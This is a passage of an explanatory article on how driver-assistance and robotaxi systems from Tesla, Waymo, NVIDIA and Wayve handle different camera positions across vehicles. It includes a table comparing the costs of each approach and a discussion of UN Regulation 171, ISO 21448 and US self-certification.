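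The Cybertruck, Tesla's pickup, is closer to a change of vehicle. Deliveries began in November 2023, and the first owners received Full Self-Driving about ten months later. The truck has a very different body with cameras in new places, but it also has steer-by-wire and rear-wheel steering, so a planner has to learn how the truck responds as well as how the road looks from it. Tesla already had the rectification layer it described in 2021, which suggests that converting images to a common camera did not make the move immediate. It is unknown how much of the delay was due to the cameras, the truck's dynamics or Tesla's other priorities.

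### Waymo's new vehicle and sensors

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, changed the vehicle and almost all the sensors at the same time. Its fifth-generation driving system, on the Jaguar I-PACE, has 29 cameras, five lidars and six radars. Waymo presented the sixth generation in August 2024 on a van-like electric vehicle built by Zeekr, and listed 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars.

Waymo said that the new system built on experience from earlier generations and would be ready to drive without a person behind the wheel in about half the time. The system had already driven thousands of miles on real roads and millions in simulation. In February 2026, about 18 months after the presentation, Waymo announced that it had begun driverless operation.

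Wayve's four weeks and Waymo's eighteen months are not directly comparable, because Wayve's period ends at a first road test with a supervising driver and Waymo's ends at a vehicle with nobody at the wheel. Waymo also has lidar to measure distances, and it could use its old lidar recordings to render training images for the new cameras, as Kuang and colleagues did. Waymo did not say in its announcement what share of its old data it reused or how well the old networks performed on the new cameras.

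### One sensor layout for many vehicles

NVIDIA tries to avoid part of the problem by standardising the hardware. Its Hyperion architecture specifies a computer and a set of sensors that different carmakers can adopt. The version announced in October 2025, Hyperion 10, has 14 cameras, nine radars, one lidar and 12 ultrasonic sensors.

Even Wayve, which describes its products as hardware-agnostic, will use Hyperion's computing and sensor architecture for driverless Stellantis vehicles in a French project announced in October 2026, according to Europa Press' *Wayve se une a Nvidia y Stellantis para impulsar el vehículo autónomo*. This is consistent with the claim that Wayve's software can adapt to different hardware, but it suggests that the partners see a benefit in adapting it less.

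Using a shared camera layout across vehicles can keep the lenses the same, but the cameras will still be higher on a van than on a city car. The distances between cameras also depend on the vehicle's body, unless all the cameras are in one roof module of fixed size.

### What each approach costs

Companies combine these approaches, so the examples in the table are not exclusive.

| Approach | Example | Main cost | Limit |
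|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the sensor layout | NVIDIA's Hyperion | Every model carries the full set of sensors, and its body has to accommodate them | Camera height and spacing still vary with the body |
| Correct the images | Tesla's rectification, comma's openpilot | Little computing, but accurate calibration of every car | Inexact when a camera's position changes; cannot restore missing views |
| Train on a mixed fleet | Wayve | Recording and storing data from many vehicles | Camera positions outside the fleet's range remain untested |
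| Retrain and revalidate for each platform | Tesla's AI4 networks, Waymo's sixth generation | New data, training runs and road tests each time | The work grows with the number of platforms |

For a group with as many models as Stellantis, the last approach is expensive if it means a separate network for each car. A large robotaxi operator with one or two vehicle types can afford it more easily. Mixed training moves much of the expense to the start, and each added vehicle improves coverage for the next. Testing is still necessary, since Bader and colleagues' detector lost accuracy on new rigs even after training on six.

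None of the launches isolates the effect of the cameras. The Grecale is much heavier than the 500e and steers and brakes differently. Oh and Park attributed their planner's sharp drop in performance on other vehicles to such differences. A new computer can allow a larger network, and radar or lidar can compensate for poor distance estimates from the cameras. A company could measure the effect of the cameras by mounting the new rig on the old vehicle and recording the old network's driving errors before any retraining. Wayve and Stellantis have published no such comparison for their three prototypes.

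### Approval and safety standards

UN Regulation No. 171, in force since September 2024, governs supervised assistance systems of this kind in Europe and other places that apply UN vehicle rules. Under the regulation, vehicles belong to the same type if they do not differ in essential respects, including the design of the assistance system and any vehicle features that significantly influence its performance. If a manufacturer modifies the type, it must notify the authority that approved it. The authority then decides whether it can extend the existing approval or has to grant a new one.

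This rule would apply to a change in camera position if it significantly affected performance. The regulation sets no limit in centimetres or degrees and does not require the manufacturer to retrain a network. The manufacturer must use an audit of its development and tests on tracks and public roads to show that the system is safe. Much therefore depends on how the manufacturer and the authority judge the change. Caution is warranted because, in the earlier tests, a shift of one metre barely affected some planners and disabled others.

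ISO 21448, an international standard on the safety of the intended functionality, covers hazards that arise even when no part is broken. One example is a network that places a car 25% too near because the new vehicle's camera is higher. Developers following the standard identify the conditions that trigger such behaviour, test for them and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. They set their own pass criteria, because the standard does not specify, for example, how many kilometres of testing a new camera position requires.

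In the United States, by contrast, no federal authority approves a supervised driving system before it goes on sale. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards. Stellantis plans to launch there first, and unless the rules change before 2028, it will decide for itself how much testing each new camera arrangement needs.
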